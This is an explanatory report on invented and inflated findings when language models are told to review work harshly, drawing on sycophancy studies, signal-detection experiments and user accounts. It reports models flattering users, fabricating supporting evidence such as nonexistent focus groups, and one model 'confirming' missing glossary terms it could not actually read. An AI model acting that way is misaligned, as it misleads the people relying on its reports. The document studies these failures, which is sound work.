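# Invented Errors in Hostile Reviews by Language Models

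## What a hostile review pass is and why people ask for one

A hostile review pass is a separate step in which someone tells a language model to attack a piece of work and report its weaknesses. The work may be an essay, a computer program, a scientific paper or a business plan, and often another language model wrote it. People ask for a hostile pass because a model's ordinary feedback tends to be too kind, and because the attacks do find real weaknesses. But the reviewing model also invents weaknesses. It may object to a sentence the author never wrote, or draw a damning conclusion that does not follow from the text.

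### How an instruction steers a model

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Moreira (2026) explains in *IACDM*, which describes a method for building software with AI, that the model selects each token according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. This text, called the context, includes the user's instruction (the prompt), the work under review and whatever the model has already written in reply. Developers often put a standing instruction, the system prompt, ahead of everything else. The context does not retrain the model. An instruction to be ruthless makes a sentence that begins with a fault more probable than one that begins with a compliment, whether or not the work has that fault.

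An instruction can greatly change how a model behaves without changing what it knows. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under several system prompts. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, another told it to do the reverse, and a baseline gave neither instruction. On neutral test questions, the model scored between 53% and 54% in every condition. After a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers, its final accuracy was 82% under the instruction to be accurate, 60% at baseline and 9% under the instruction to agree.

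### Why ordinary feedback is too mild

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to slant its answers toward what the user appears to want. To measure its effect on feedback, Naveed and Fain had the model comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, once after a neutral request and once after a request with an added remark such as "I wrote" or "I really like". GPT-4o, an older model, judged which of the two comments on the same work was more positive. If the remark had no effect, the comment that followed it should be judged more positive about half the time, excluding ties. At baseline, this happened 79.5% of the time after "I wrote" and 94.7% of the time after "I really like".

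After "I really dislike" the figure was 2.2%, so the feedback became more negative in nearly all comparisons, although the work was the same. This result matters as much for hostile reviews as the other two, because it suggests that a user who signals dislike may get a different bias instead of a more accurate judgement. The test covers one model and records only which comment was more positive, not by how much.

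Asking for candour helps somewhat. When the model was told to be accurate, the figure for "I really like" fell to 65.2%, still well above half. In *When you should lie to the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reports that a request for critical feedback tends to produce just enough criticism to satisfy the request, and he recommends telling the model that somebody else wrote the work. The measurements modestly support this. "I did not write" got the more positive comment in 45.6% of comparisons, so it avoids the extra praise that authors get but makes the model only slightly stricter than a neutral request does.

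Models from many companies tend to favor the user's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies questions about decisions in which the user mentioned leaning one way. Every model, on average, raised more points for that leaning than against it. How often a model praises excessively depends heavily on the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to moral reasoning and in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions. People therefore have more reason to distrust a model's compliment on an essay than on a calculation.

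Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings that reward agreeable answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this explanation overemphasizes the wish for approval. They added false claims to factual questions and found that models also followed claims from third parties, and followed apparently expert sources more often than they followed the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference. They argue that a model treats assertions in its context as evidence and sometimes gives them far too much weight. If that is right, a prompt that assumes a work contains errors may also act as evidence, though their experiments used multiple-choice questions rather than reviews.

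Models are also mild when they act as referees and have no author to please. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, gave models the reviewing guidelines of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 50 papers submitted to it. Human reviewers gave the papers a mean score of 4.3. GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open-weight models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, gave 7.9. Yet GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, against 11 in a human review. GPT-5 scored the papers too generously even though it listed many complaints, so asking for more complaints would not obviously fix the problem.

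Some models are less lenient. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three companies' models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers. Google's Gemini rated papers generously, while the OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers and those accepted for poster presentation much as the human reviewers did.

### What a separate review step adds

If a user asks for criticism in the same conversation that produced the work, the model's context still holds the reasoning that led to it. Anthropic's *best practices*, a guide to its programming tool Claude Code, recommends an "adversarial review step" in a fresh context, where the reviewer sees only the changes to the program and the criteria for judging them. Teaching slides from UT Austin add that such a reviewer is not necessarily smarter, but is useful because it is independent of the builder's account of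 the work. A reviewer can be independent without being hostile, and some tools offer the two separately. Vaughan (2026), in *codex-plugin-cc*, describes a plugin that OpenAI released in March 2026, which has one command for an ordinary code review and another for an "adversarial review" that challenges design decisions.

The idea has human forerunners in the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against proposed saints, and the red team, which an organisation assigns to attack its own plans or defences. Assigned dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of three versions of an assigned one. A model told to object is closer to the assigned advocate, although the experiment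 measured the solutions people produced, not whether the objections were true.

### Five kinds of hostile instruction

"Be brutal" and "find at least ten problems" are quite different instructions, though people use them interchangeably. The difference is easiest to see when the work is sound.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What a truthful reviewer can reply if the work is sound |
|---|---|---|
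| Harsh tone | "Do not be polite." | "It is sound," in blunt words |
| Hostile role | "You are a hostile critic." | "I found no fault," which fits the role badly |
| Order to refute | "Try to refute this proof." | "I tried and failed" |
| Minimum number of problems | "Name three holes in the logic." | "There are fewer than three," which disobeys the instruction |
| Fixed verdict | "Explain why this paper must be rejected." | Nothing that obeys the instruction |

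A harsh tone affects only the wording of a review. A hostile role also pushes the reviewer to find fault, but leaves the outcome open. The role may even be too weak. Moreira argues that sycophancy softens adversarial personas too, and prefers a checklist of things to examine. A reviewer ordered to refute something may try and honestly fail. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a system for finding software defects, gives some of its models "kill mandates", orders to refute other models' bug reports before a human has to read them.

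A reviewer told to find a minimum number of problems may be unable to comply honestly. BMAD's developers wrote a rule of this kind for their framework for building software with AI, requiring reviewers to find issues. Anthropic says that even without a minimum, a reviewer whose prompt asks for gaps will usually report some when the work is sound. The company offers this as practical advice and gives no figures. It recommends asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

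A fixed verdict is a conclusion the model is required to reach, set before it has examined anything. This need not lead to falsehood. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a devil's-advocate prompt for groups choosing among job applicants. The model must identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival, without fabricating the applicants' attributes. It can do this because most applicants have some real strengths, but a reviewer required to explain why a correct proof is wrong has no real errors to cite.

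Everyday prompts often mix these kinds. Amanda Caswell's Tom's Guide article *I tested the 'Potato' prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* describes a prompt that tells the chatbot to become a "Hostile Critic" and not to be polite. It also asks for three holes in the logic, two assumptions made without evidence and one counter-argument. Caswell tried it on a plan to sell pizza that tastes like cold leftovers and judged Claude the harshest of the three. Harshness is little evidence of accuracy, and a bad objection in such a reply could come from the hostile role or from having to find a third hole.

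### Real, inflated and invented findings

A finding is one weakness that a reviewer claims to have found. An invented finding rests on a false statement about the work or on invalid reasoning. An inflated finding is a true but minor weakness that the reviewer presents as a serious one. Consider a made-up notice of five sentences:

> (1) The town library ran a free reading club for children from June to August. (2) Of the 80 children who joined, 60 stayed to the end. (3) In September those 60 scored higher on the school reading test than pupils who had never joined. (4) The club therefore improved their reading. (5) The library will run the club again next summer.

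A hostile reviewer, also made up, returns four findings:

- "Sentence 4 does not follow. Keen readers are likelier to join a reading club and stay in it, so the 60 may have been ahead before June."
- "Sentence 1 omits the year. Without a date the whole account is worthless."
- "Sentence 2 boasts that 'nearly all' the children finished, when a quarter of them dropped out."
- "Sentence 5 gives the game away. If the club had worked, the library would not need to run it again."

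The objection about keen readers is valid and serious because it undermines the notice's main claim. The complaint about the year is inflated, because the year is missing but the argument does not depend on it. The complaint about "nearly all" is a factual fabrication (a false statement of fact in the review), because those words appear nowhere in the notice. The figure beside the false quotation is correct (20 of 80 children did leave), which makes the complaint more persuasive than it should be. The objection to sentence 5 is a reasoning error. The library does plan to repeat the club, but a success is a good reason to repeat something.

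These two kinds of invented finding need different checks. Anyone can check one in seconds by searching the notice for "nearly all." To find the mistake about sentence 5, a reader has to follow the argument, because every fact in the objection is right.

Both kinds occur in practice. *TADDLE* (2026), a tool for detecting poor AI-written peer reviews, has a category for factual errors that includes false claims that a paper lacks something it contains. It classes exaggerated minor flaws as bias. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives examples from a system in which one model solves mathematical problems and another reviews the solutions. One reviewer declared correct derivations wrong and proposed changes that led away from the right answer. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, a reviewer asserted, without justification, a formula that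 gives 42 when the correct answer is 38. These examples illustrate the failures but don't show how common they are.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well the library reviewer did. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports. The notice has two real flaws, the missing year and the faulty inference, and the reviewer caught both, so the hit rate is 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer reports as flawed. The reviewer objected to two of the three sound sentences (2, 3 and 5), so the false alarm rate is 67%. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Two of the reviewer's four findings were real, so precision is 50%.

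None of these numbers is enough by itself. A polite reviewer who mentioned only the missing year would have perfect precision and no false alarms, but would have missed the flaw that matters. The result also depends on how we count inflated findings. Here the missing year counts as real because it is a true weakness. If we counted only serious flaws, the hostile reviewer's precision would be 25%.

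Precision also depends on the quality of the work. Suppose the library adds the year to its notice and withdraws its claim that the club improved the children's reading. The notice now has no flaws, so a reviewer who must still deliver four findings will have a precision of zero. The same reviewer's precision falls as the work improves, so precision measured on weak drafts is a poor guide to precision on good ones.

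Published figures need some care too, because "false positive rate", the usual synonym for false alarm rate, is used in more than one sense. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) divides the number of objections that a panel judged clearly false by the total number of objections the reviewer made to clean copies of papers, rather than by the number of sound items. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers under a more structured prompt, its false objections fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so its "false positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%.

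## What users report about real and invented weaknesses

Several users have described what happened when they had a model attack their own work. They can check such a review well because they know what the work contains, although they also have a motive to dismiss criticism that hurts. Their accounts establish that models invent weaknesses and give a good idea of what these look like. The accounts are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people are probably more likely to write about a surprising review than an ordinary one.

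### GiveWell's criticism of its own research

The most detailed account is GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). GiveWell is a nonprofit that researches health programmes in poorer countries and directs donors' money to them. From May to September 2025 it had models criticise its research on six kinds of programme.

ChatGPT 5 Pro first summarised the academic literature on each programme. Staff then gave a model this summary, their own published report and some internal documents, and told it to act as a critical reviewer. The prompt told the model to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each mattered and keep the best 15. Staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT's criticisms the most consistently useful.

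GiveWell's researchers spent about an hour on each programme, picking out the criticisms that deserved a closer look.

| Programme | Criticisms produced | Worth pursuing | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
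| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | at least 15, over three runs | 3 | 0 |

One of the new criticisms concerned malnutrition treatment. GiveWell had estimated its benefit by comparing children's weight before and after. But programmes admit children when they are at their worst, and some would have gained weight anyway, so the estimate includes some natural recovery. The researchers agreed that this probably inflates the estimate, but noted that the estimate also leaves out some benefits of treatment, such as antibiotics and medical referrals.

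Eleven of the 17 criticisms that GiveWell staff kept were concerns they already had but had not mentioned in the documents they gave the model. GiveWell learned little about its programmes from them, but they are decent evidence that the model can find real problems. On seasonal malaria drugs, some of the model's criticisms matched those of a separate human team that had worked on the question for several weeks.

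GiveWell estimates that about 85% of the criticisms were unhelpful. This figure includes both criticisms the models invented and criticisms that, even if true, were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions. The share of invented criticisms is therefore presumably lower, but GiveWell does not report it. By December 2025, staff had the impression that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, partly because newer models invented less, but they had not systematically repeated the test.

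The model invented some of its supporting evidence. One criticism was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, and the evidence cited was focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. The model could not substantiate these groups when GiveWell staff asked about them, and a quick search by staff found no trace of them. The focus groups were made up, but the concern about piped water doesn't depend on them, and GiveWell still plans to investigate it. Staff would have lost a reasonable criticism if they had thrown out every one with a false citation. GiveWell thinks the model also made up the World Health Organization alerts it cited about a syphilis drug.

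Other criticisms rested entirely on an error. The models often objected to data or methods that GiveWell does not use. They also gave figures without a solid basis, such as a 15–25% loss of cost-effectiveness. GiveWell suspects that the models could not work properly with its large spreadsheets. An invented number can make a small concern look measured and serious.

In a public forum discussion of the project, GiveWell said that telling the AI to check whether the report already covered a point reduced repetition but did not end it. Using the AI to filter its own results did not help. GiveWell developed the prompt by trial and error and doesn't know which parts of it helped. Requiring 15 criticisms may have encouraged padding, but it can't fully explain the unfounded criticisms, since an earlier, simpler request also produced unfounded and sensationalised ones.

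The exercise was least useful where GiveWell had already done the most work. The literature search found syphilis studies that the researchers had not seen, but the model's output on bed nets, one of GiveWell's most thoroughly researched programmes, rarely contained anything new.

An outside developer thought GiveWell could have avoided most of the errors by dividing up the task. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes a repeat of the water review in which separate AI agents proposed criticisms, checked their facts and argued against them. Of 31 criticisms, 28 survived, and the developer counted no hallucinations. But models decided which criticisms survived, whereas GiveWell's researchers did their own selection, so we can't compare the two success rates. The developer also acknowledges the checks may have been too lenient.

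### Objections that misstate the text

In the short blog post *Consider the AI tear down* (2026), the marketing writer Seth Godin recommends asking Claude for a "detailed, specific negative review" of one's own work, a request that fixes the verdict in advance. The post ends with Claude's review of the post itself, so anyone can check the review against the text and prompt on the same page.

Godin writes that people are less likely to take such a review personally, because it does not come from a person, and that they may find some truth in it. Claude's review misstates the first point as advice not to take the criticism seriously, then says Godin contradicts himself by also promising some truth. Godin never gave that advice, and without it there is no contradiction. Other objections in the review are fair. Godin does suggest fake praise as the remedy for upsetting fake criticism, and his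 post never mentions the value of criticism from people who have read the work.

Godin adds a second reply, in which Claude attacks the review. The reply rejects the supposed contradiction, but it wrongly claims that the post recommends practising how to receive criticism, when Godin advises against making the exercise a habit. This error favoured the post, now that Claude was attacking the review instead.

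Misstatements are harder to spot in a longer document. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, the lawyer Guttenbeil (2026) describes asking AI tools to tear apart carefully argued documents. Guttenbeil writes that the tools make up weaknesses almost every time. They fault the document for ignoring points that it explicitly addresses, which is a factual fabrication. They also list the same point as both a strength and a weakness, which is at best a confusing way to describe a mixed feature and at worst a reasoning error. Guttenbeil occasionally finds an observation worth keeping. Guttenbeil does not identify the documents or which model reviewed each one, and chose strong documents, which have fewer real flaws for a reviewer to find.

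Guttenbeil argues that a false weakness is harder to catch than a false legal citation. A lawyer can search a database and find within minutes that a case doesn't exist. No database lists the weaknesses of a contract, so the reader must either understand the subject or read the whole document critically, and people often consult a model to avoid doing that. The argument applies to false claims of omissions and reasoning errors, but not to false quotations.

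Guttenbeil recommends repeatedly challenging the objections. After three to five rounds, the model supposedly drops the invented ones and starts to engage with the text. This may work for an author who knows which objections are false. But models also back down when they are right, as GPT-5.4-mini often did in Naveed and Fain's experiment. A retraction is therefore poor evidence that the weakness was invented, and the author still has to check the document.

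A reviewer may also lack access to much of the text. An author who signs as NR used Claude Opus 4.1 in "red team" mode to look for errors in a draft book on data analysis, and accepted its offer to check the glossary for missing terms. Its first list included both missing terms and terms that were already there. When NR told it to check the glossary itself, it returned a list of terms that it could "confirm" were missing, including "data drift". NR doubted this and asked it to look again. The model, which had earlier assured NR that it could read the files, replied that it could not see the glossary entries. It later said that it could see the book's headings and some fragments but was struggling to read the main text. Whether or not this explanation was accurate, the "confirmed" omissions were unreliable.

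Splitting up a text can also lead a model to invent errors. RoastMyPost, a web tool for reviewing blog posts, divides a post into pieces and runs ready-made checks on them, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users choose the checks but don't have to write a hostile instruction. One author complained that the tool flagged unjustified leaps in logic in an introduction when the justification came in the second half of the post. The same author said it also found a real technical mistake and a superfluous word. Another found that it had marked the post's main thesis as false, based on arguments that the post set out to rebut. A third reported that it flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent. The tool's developer agreed that the fallacy check was overzealous, and explained that it made mistakes about anything newer than its training data because it could not search the web. The developer had preferred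 showing too many errors to showing too few.

### Proofs and code

Criticisms of technical work can be confirmed more reliably. In *Proofreader*, Ward (2026) describes a Claude-based tool that checks mathematical proofs for mistakes before an author submits a paper. Its adversarial mode, for authors who want the harshest possible reviewer, makes the audit stricter and settles close calls against the paper.

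Ward ran early versions of the tool on published research about real-time systems, in which computers must finish jobs by set deadlines. In one paper, it found a flaw in the equations for checking whether a group of jobs can all finish on time. The equations prevented two jobs on the same processor from each running before the other, but did not require either one to run first. Suppose two jobs take 3 units of time each and are both due at time 5. One processor needs until time 6 to finish them, yet a schedule that finishes both by time 5 satisfies the equations. Anyone can check this example by hand, and the paper's author has since acknowledged a related error in a public list of corrections.

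The tool's most common false alarms were "gaps" in proofs where the author had reasonably left out a familiar step. In these cases, the tool correctly reports that a step is missing. The finding is inflated if it presents a harmless omission as a serious defect. It is a reasoning error if it concludes that the theorem is unproved, although the missing step follows from a standard result. Ward gives no overall error rate because experts have yet to confirm most of the tool's findings.

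In *Can AI do replications?*, Michael Wiebe gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the text and code of an economics paper about inventors in which he had already found ten problems. He told GPT-5.2 to look for fatal flaws, not to assume that the code worked and not to be "overly nice" to the paper. He graded the answers himself and gave the two models average scores of 5.8 and 5.9 out of 10. Both found a serious error in code that was supposed to calculate changes within each city. The code did not sort the data by city first, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's.

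The prompt also gave an example of a fatal flaw: code that works only if the data cover every subject in every period. GPT-5.2 focused on this example and found code that dealt with missing periods for a single table, which it wrongly took to affect all the paper's results. In one case this led it to understate a real error, so a false statement about a work can hide a flaw as well as invent one. The mistake also suggests that an example in a prompt can distort a review even when it is meant only as an illustration. Wiebe notes that the test measured only missed problems. He did not give the models correct results to see whether they would also object to those.

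Wiebe also tried Refine, a commercial reviewing tool that takes no instructions from the user. It averaged 2.3, though it is not designed to check code and seems to have misread some of it by dropping underscores. Jessica Hullman, who also uses Refine, is more optimistic about such tools. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Hullman predicts that many, perhaps most, of the problems found by the best tools will be real. This is an informed expectation rather than a count of real and invented problems.

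### Reviews without a hostile instruction

A journal ran one of Alexis Akira Toda's economics papers through Refine, and the report was sophisticated but contained incorrect statements. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) then tested several models on four published papers, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. He asked the models whether a particular result or proof was correct, and did not tell them to be hostile.

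The most common failure was missing the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 initially accepted a faulty proof in a well-known 1985 paper by Jean Tirole. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro raised several concerns but still called the core logic correct. Refine flagged several issues that Toda considered nitpicking, which shows that a review can nitpick and still be too lenient. All four acknowledged the mistake after Toda pointed them toward it. Like Guttenbeil, he knew the answer before he pressed them.

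In two of the other papers, ChatGPT Pro found the faulty reasoning after the first neutral question. Corrections to both papers were already public, so the model may have seen them in training. Still, these cases suggest that a strong model does not always need a hostile prompt to find a serious flaw.

A model can also invent a flaw without being asked for a hostile review. In KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, testers asked GPT-5.6 Terra ordinary business questions about three small datasets. They then gave the model its own answers, said the numbers were going into a presentation for executives, and asked it to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a wrong row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards. In another, it invented a correction that made a right answer wrong.

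Hostile wording therefore can't be the only cause of invented findings, though it may make them more common. Finding out would require giving the same model the same work with and without the hostile wording and checking both sets of findings, which none of these users did.

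## How a suspicious instruction changes the readiness to object

No published experiment appears to have changed only the hostile wording of a request and then checked every finding the model reported. Several experiments have tested part of this, mostly by having a model give a yes-or-no verdict on work whose quality the researchers already know, so that they can count hits and false alarms. In these experiments, a suspicious instruction generally makes a model object more often to both sound and flawed work, without making it much better at telling the two apart.

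### Discrimination and threshold

A reviewer can catch more flaws by getting better at telling flawed work from sound work, or by objecting more readily to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human perception, separates the two.

Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspect it is. Flawed items look more suspect on average, but impressions vary, so those of flawed and sound items form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer objects to every item that looks more suspect than some cut-off. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The decision threshold (c) is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves. The lower c is, the more readily the reviewer objects, and a c of zero means no bias either way.

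Both numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1.

In a made-up example, someone gives a model the same 1,000 items twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hostile one. One hundred of the items are flawed.

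| | Neutral prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Threshold c | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| Flawed items reported | 70 | 85 |
| Sound items reported | 360 | 540 |
| Precision | 16% | 14% |

With the hostile prompt, the reviewer catches 15 more flawed items but raises 180 more false alarms. Its d′ has not changed; it has lowered its threshold for objecting. A user who looked only at the extra hits would mistake this for improvement. How bad this is depends on the work. If half the items were flawed, precision would fall from 64% to 59%, and many people would accept that in exchange for the extra hits.

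The theory roughly fits language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by people or by AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. This moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the prompt. Across all comparisons, the threshold moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. A prompt written as if a draft is full of mistakes may work similarly, by making flaws seem common.

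These measures count only verdicts, not the reasons for them, which is an important limitation here. A reviewer who rejects a flawed proof because of an invented error still scores a hit.

### The same code in different contexts

The most thorough experiment comes from software security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code and changed only the text around it. Their main test used 435 snippets with a known security vulnerability and 435 benign counterparts. Every prompt told the model to act as a security reviewer and give a verdict, a line number and an explanation of at most ten words.

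With the neutral prompt, the model had to say whether the code was safe or vulnerable. With one pair of alternatives, it had to either "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or "identify potential violations" of them. The second wording is far milder than "be brutal", but it still directs the model to look for faults. The table gives each prompt's hit rate and then its false alarm rate, in percent.

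| Model | Neutral | Verify compliance | Identify violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91 / 91 | 82 / 89 | 97 / 99 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52 / 49 | 38 / 38 | 68 / 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33 / 28 | 43 / 45 | 65 / 64 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39 / 38 | 45 / 44 | 76 / 75 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82 / 83 | 66 / 81 | 92 / 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 / 86 | 83 / 79 | 94 / 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 / 63 | 76 / 68 | 92 / 92 |
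| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 / 80 | 91 / 87 | 97 / 94 |

Asking for violations raised the hit rate by 16 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, and the false alarm rate by about 20. Only LLaMA 3.3 gained more hits than false alarms. Precision with this prompt stayed between 49% and 52% for every model. Half the snippets were vulnerable, so flagging code at random would give a precision of about 50%.

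Some of these false alarms may be what this report calls inflated findings. Code can break a secure coding guideline without being vulnerable, and a model asked for potential violations may have reported a real but harmless one.

A second pair of prompts kept the task the same but mentioned consequences. One included a reassurance that recognising safe code prevents unnecessary delays, and the other a warning that a missed vulnerability can lead to a security breach. The hit rate was 14 to 36 points higher with the warning than with the reassurance, and the false alarm rate was 19 to 37 points higher. Compared with the neutral prompt, the reassurance cut the hit rate by 25 points, while the warning left it almost unchanged. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the warning adds nothing new because models already associate security reviews with the danger of a breach.

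The researchers also tried naming the code's author and reporting the result of an earlier scan in the prompt. Across all contexts and models, each extra percentage point of hits came with about one extra point of false alarms (the fitted slope was 0.994). Claude's hit rate was 89% when told that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" and 61% when told it had marked the code "SAFE". Its false alarm rates were 84% and 51%. GPT-5.2 reacted the other way and flagged less code when told that the earlier scan had found a problem.

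The nearly equal rise in hits and false alarms may not generalize, because the models were very poor at the task to begin with. By the formula above, Gemini, the best of them under the neutral prompt, had a d′ of only about 0.5, and five of the eight were below 0.15. When a reviewer can hardly tell the two groups apart, anything that makes it object more must raise both rates by about the same amount. The experiment does show that the suspicious instruction didn't make these weak reviewers better.

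Shahriar and colleagues also examined the reasons behind GPT-5.2's new verdicts on nine vulnerable snippets. GPT-5.2 called these snippets safe under the neutral prompt but flagged them when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer. This attribution was meant to reassure the model but made it more suspicious. All nine count as new hits, but GPT-5.2 identified the real vulnerability in two, was partly right in another two and was clearly wrong in five.

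One of the nine snippets assumes that certain names are unique and crashes if they are not. GPT-5.2 had called this code safe. It now called the code vulnerable, but warned about a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid), which the code does not have. Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight models, although they give counts only for GPT-5.2. Nine snippets are too few for a reliable rate, and the ten-word limit may have made the explanations worse. The result is still a good reason to check an objection even when the work is flawed.

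### When the reviewer is already good

A stronger reviewer faces a different problem, because it may have few flaws left to catch. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The models saw several restaurants and excerpts from their reviews, and always had the evidence to spot a bad recommendation. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully another AI had supposedly checked them. The researchers varied only how detailed this account was.

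The reviewers caught about 99% of the bad recommendations when given no account and 100% when given the most detailed one, while their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Their ability to tell bad recommendations from sound ones changed little, from 2.42 to 2.68, but their threshold for objecting fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Because they already caught nearly all the bad recommendations, the extra suspicion mostly led them to object to sound ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations are bad, the more suspicious reviewer is worth using only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

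The models differed widely. With the most detailed account, Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected 96% of the good recommendations, up from 58%. The rate rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's stated confidence was no help in spotting its errors, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

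Many of the false alarms had an understandable cause. In one version, the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the false alarms cited this. Adding the names removed that complaint and reduced the number of false alarms. About half of those that remained came from treating a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. Hostile reviewers of essays can easily make the same reasoning error when they treat a claim as false because the author has not proved it.

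This experiment varied the material under review and used no hostile wording. It shows how a lower threshold for objecting affects a competent reviewer. Together with the security experiment, it suggests that suspicion is most useful when a reviewer can recognise flaws but hesitates to point them out.

### Harsh, negative and strict prompts

Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an article on a University of Idaho website, comes closest to changing only the tone. Overton had GPT-OSS-120B grade the explanations that four models gave for classifying each of 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative. It graded them on nine criteria, such as fluency and factuality, using a five-point scale. Overton then added three lines to the prompt that told the grader to be a harsh critic, "extremely harsh, but fair". Both versions of the prompt told it to be very critical and not to find fault where there was none.

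The average grade fell for every model on eight of the nine criteria, usually by less than 0.3 points. Relevance stayed at or just below a perfect 5. The main exception was coherence, where GPT-OSS's grade for its own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other three models lost about half a point or less.

Overton found the harsh version more useful because it spread the grades out. But a wider spread helps only if worse explanations get the lower grades, and nobody checked whether they did. On coherence, most of the new difference between models came from GPT-OSS grading its own work more harshly. The lower grades may reflect real flaws that it hadn't penalized before, or they may be an overreaction to the instruction, as Overton suspects.

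Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues ran a larger test in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (2025). They had three models review 400 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, half of them accepted and half rejected. The negative prompt went beyond tone and asked the model to recommend rejection and give a low overall score. The average score fell by 1.4 to 1.7 points out of 10 in five of the six combinations of model and conference. It also fell in the sixth, Gemini 1.5 Flash on ICLR papers, but the published tables give different figures for the drop.

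The models did what the prompt asked, so the lower scores alone are little evidence of their judgement. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for ICLR papers also fell, from 1.11 under the ordinary prompt to 0.44 under the negative one, because the model gave a large share of the papers a 3. Scores this close together make it harder to separate good papers from bad ones. The models were already poor at this under the ordinary prompt, where their scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ significantly in 15 of 24 comparisons. Bonifazi and colleagues did not check whether the weaknesses in the negative reviews were real.

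Research on mathematical proofs comes closest to both testing strict wording and checking whether the reported errors are real. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared three existing grading prompts. Under the strictest, which demands a step-by-step evaluation, most models missed almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and flawed proofs, dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues point out that a model can miss almost no flawed proofs either by finding the errors or by calling most proofs wrong.

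To find out which, they checked whether the model named the right error. They had an AI system develop 12 new prompts for GPT-OSS-120B and tried them on 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt, called "Extreme Skeptic", the model correctly identified the error in 108 proofs, or 77%. Strict instructions can evidently produce many real findings, but also false alarms, at rates of up to 37.3% on correct proofs across the 12 prompts.

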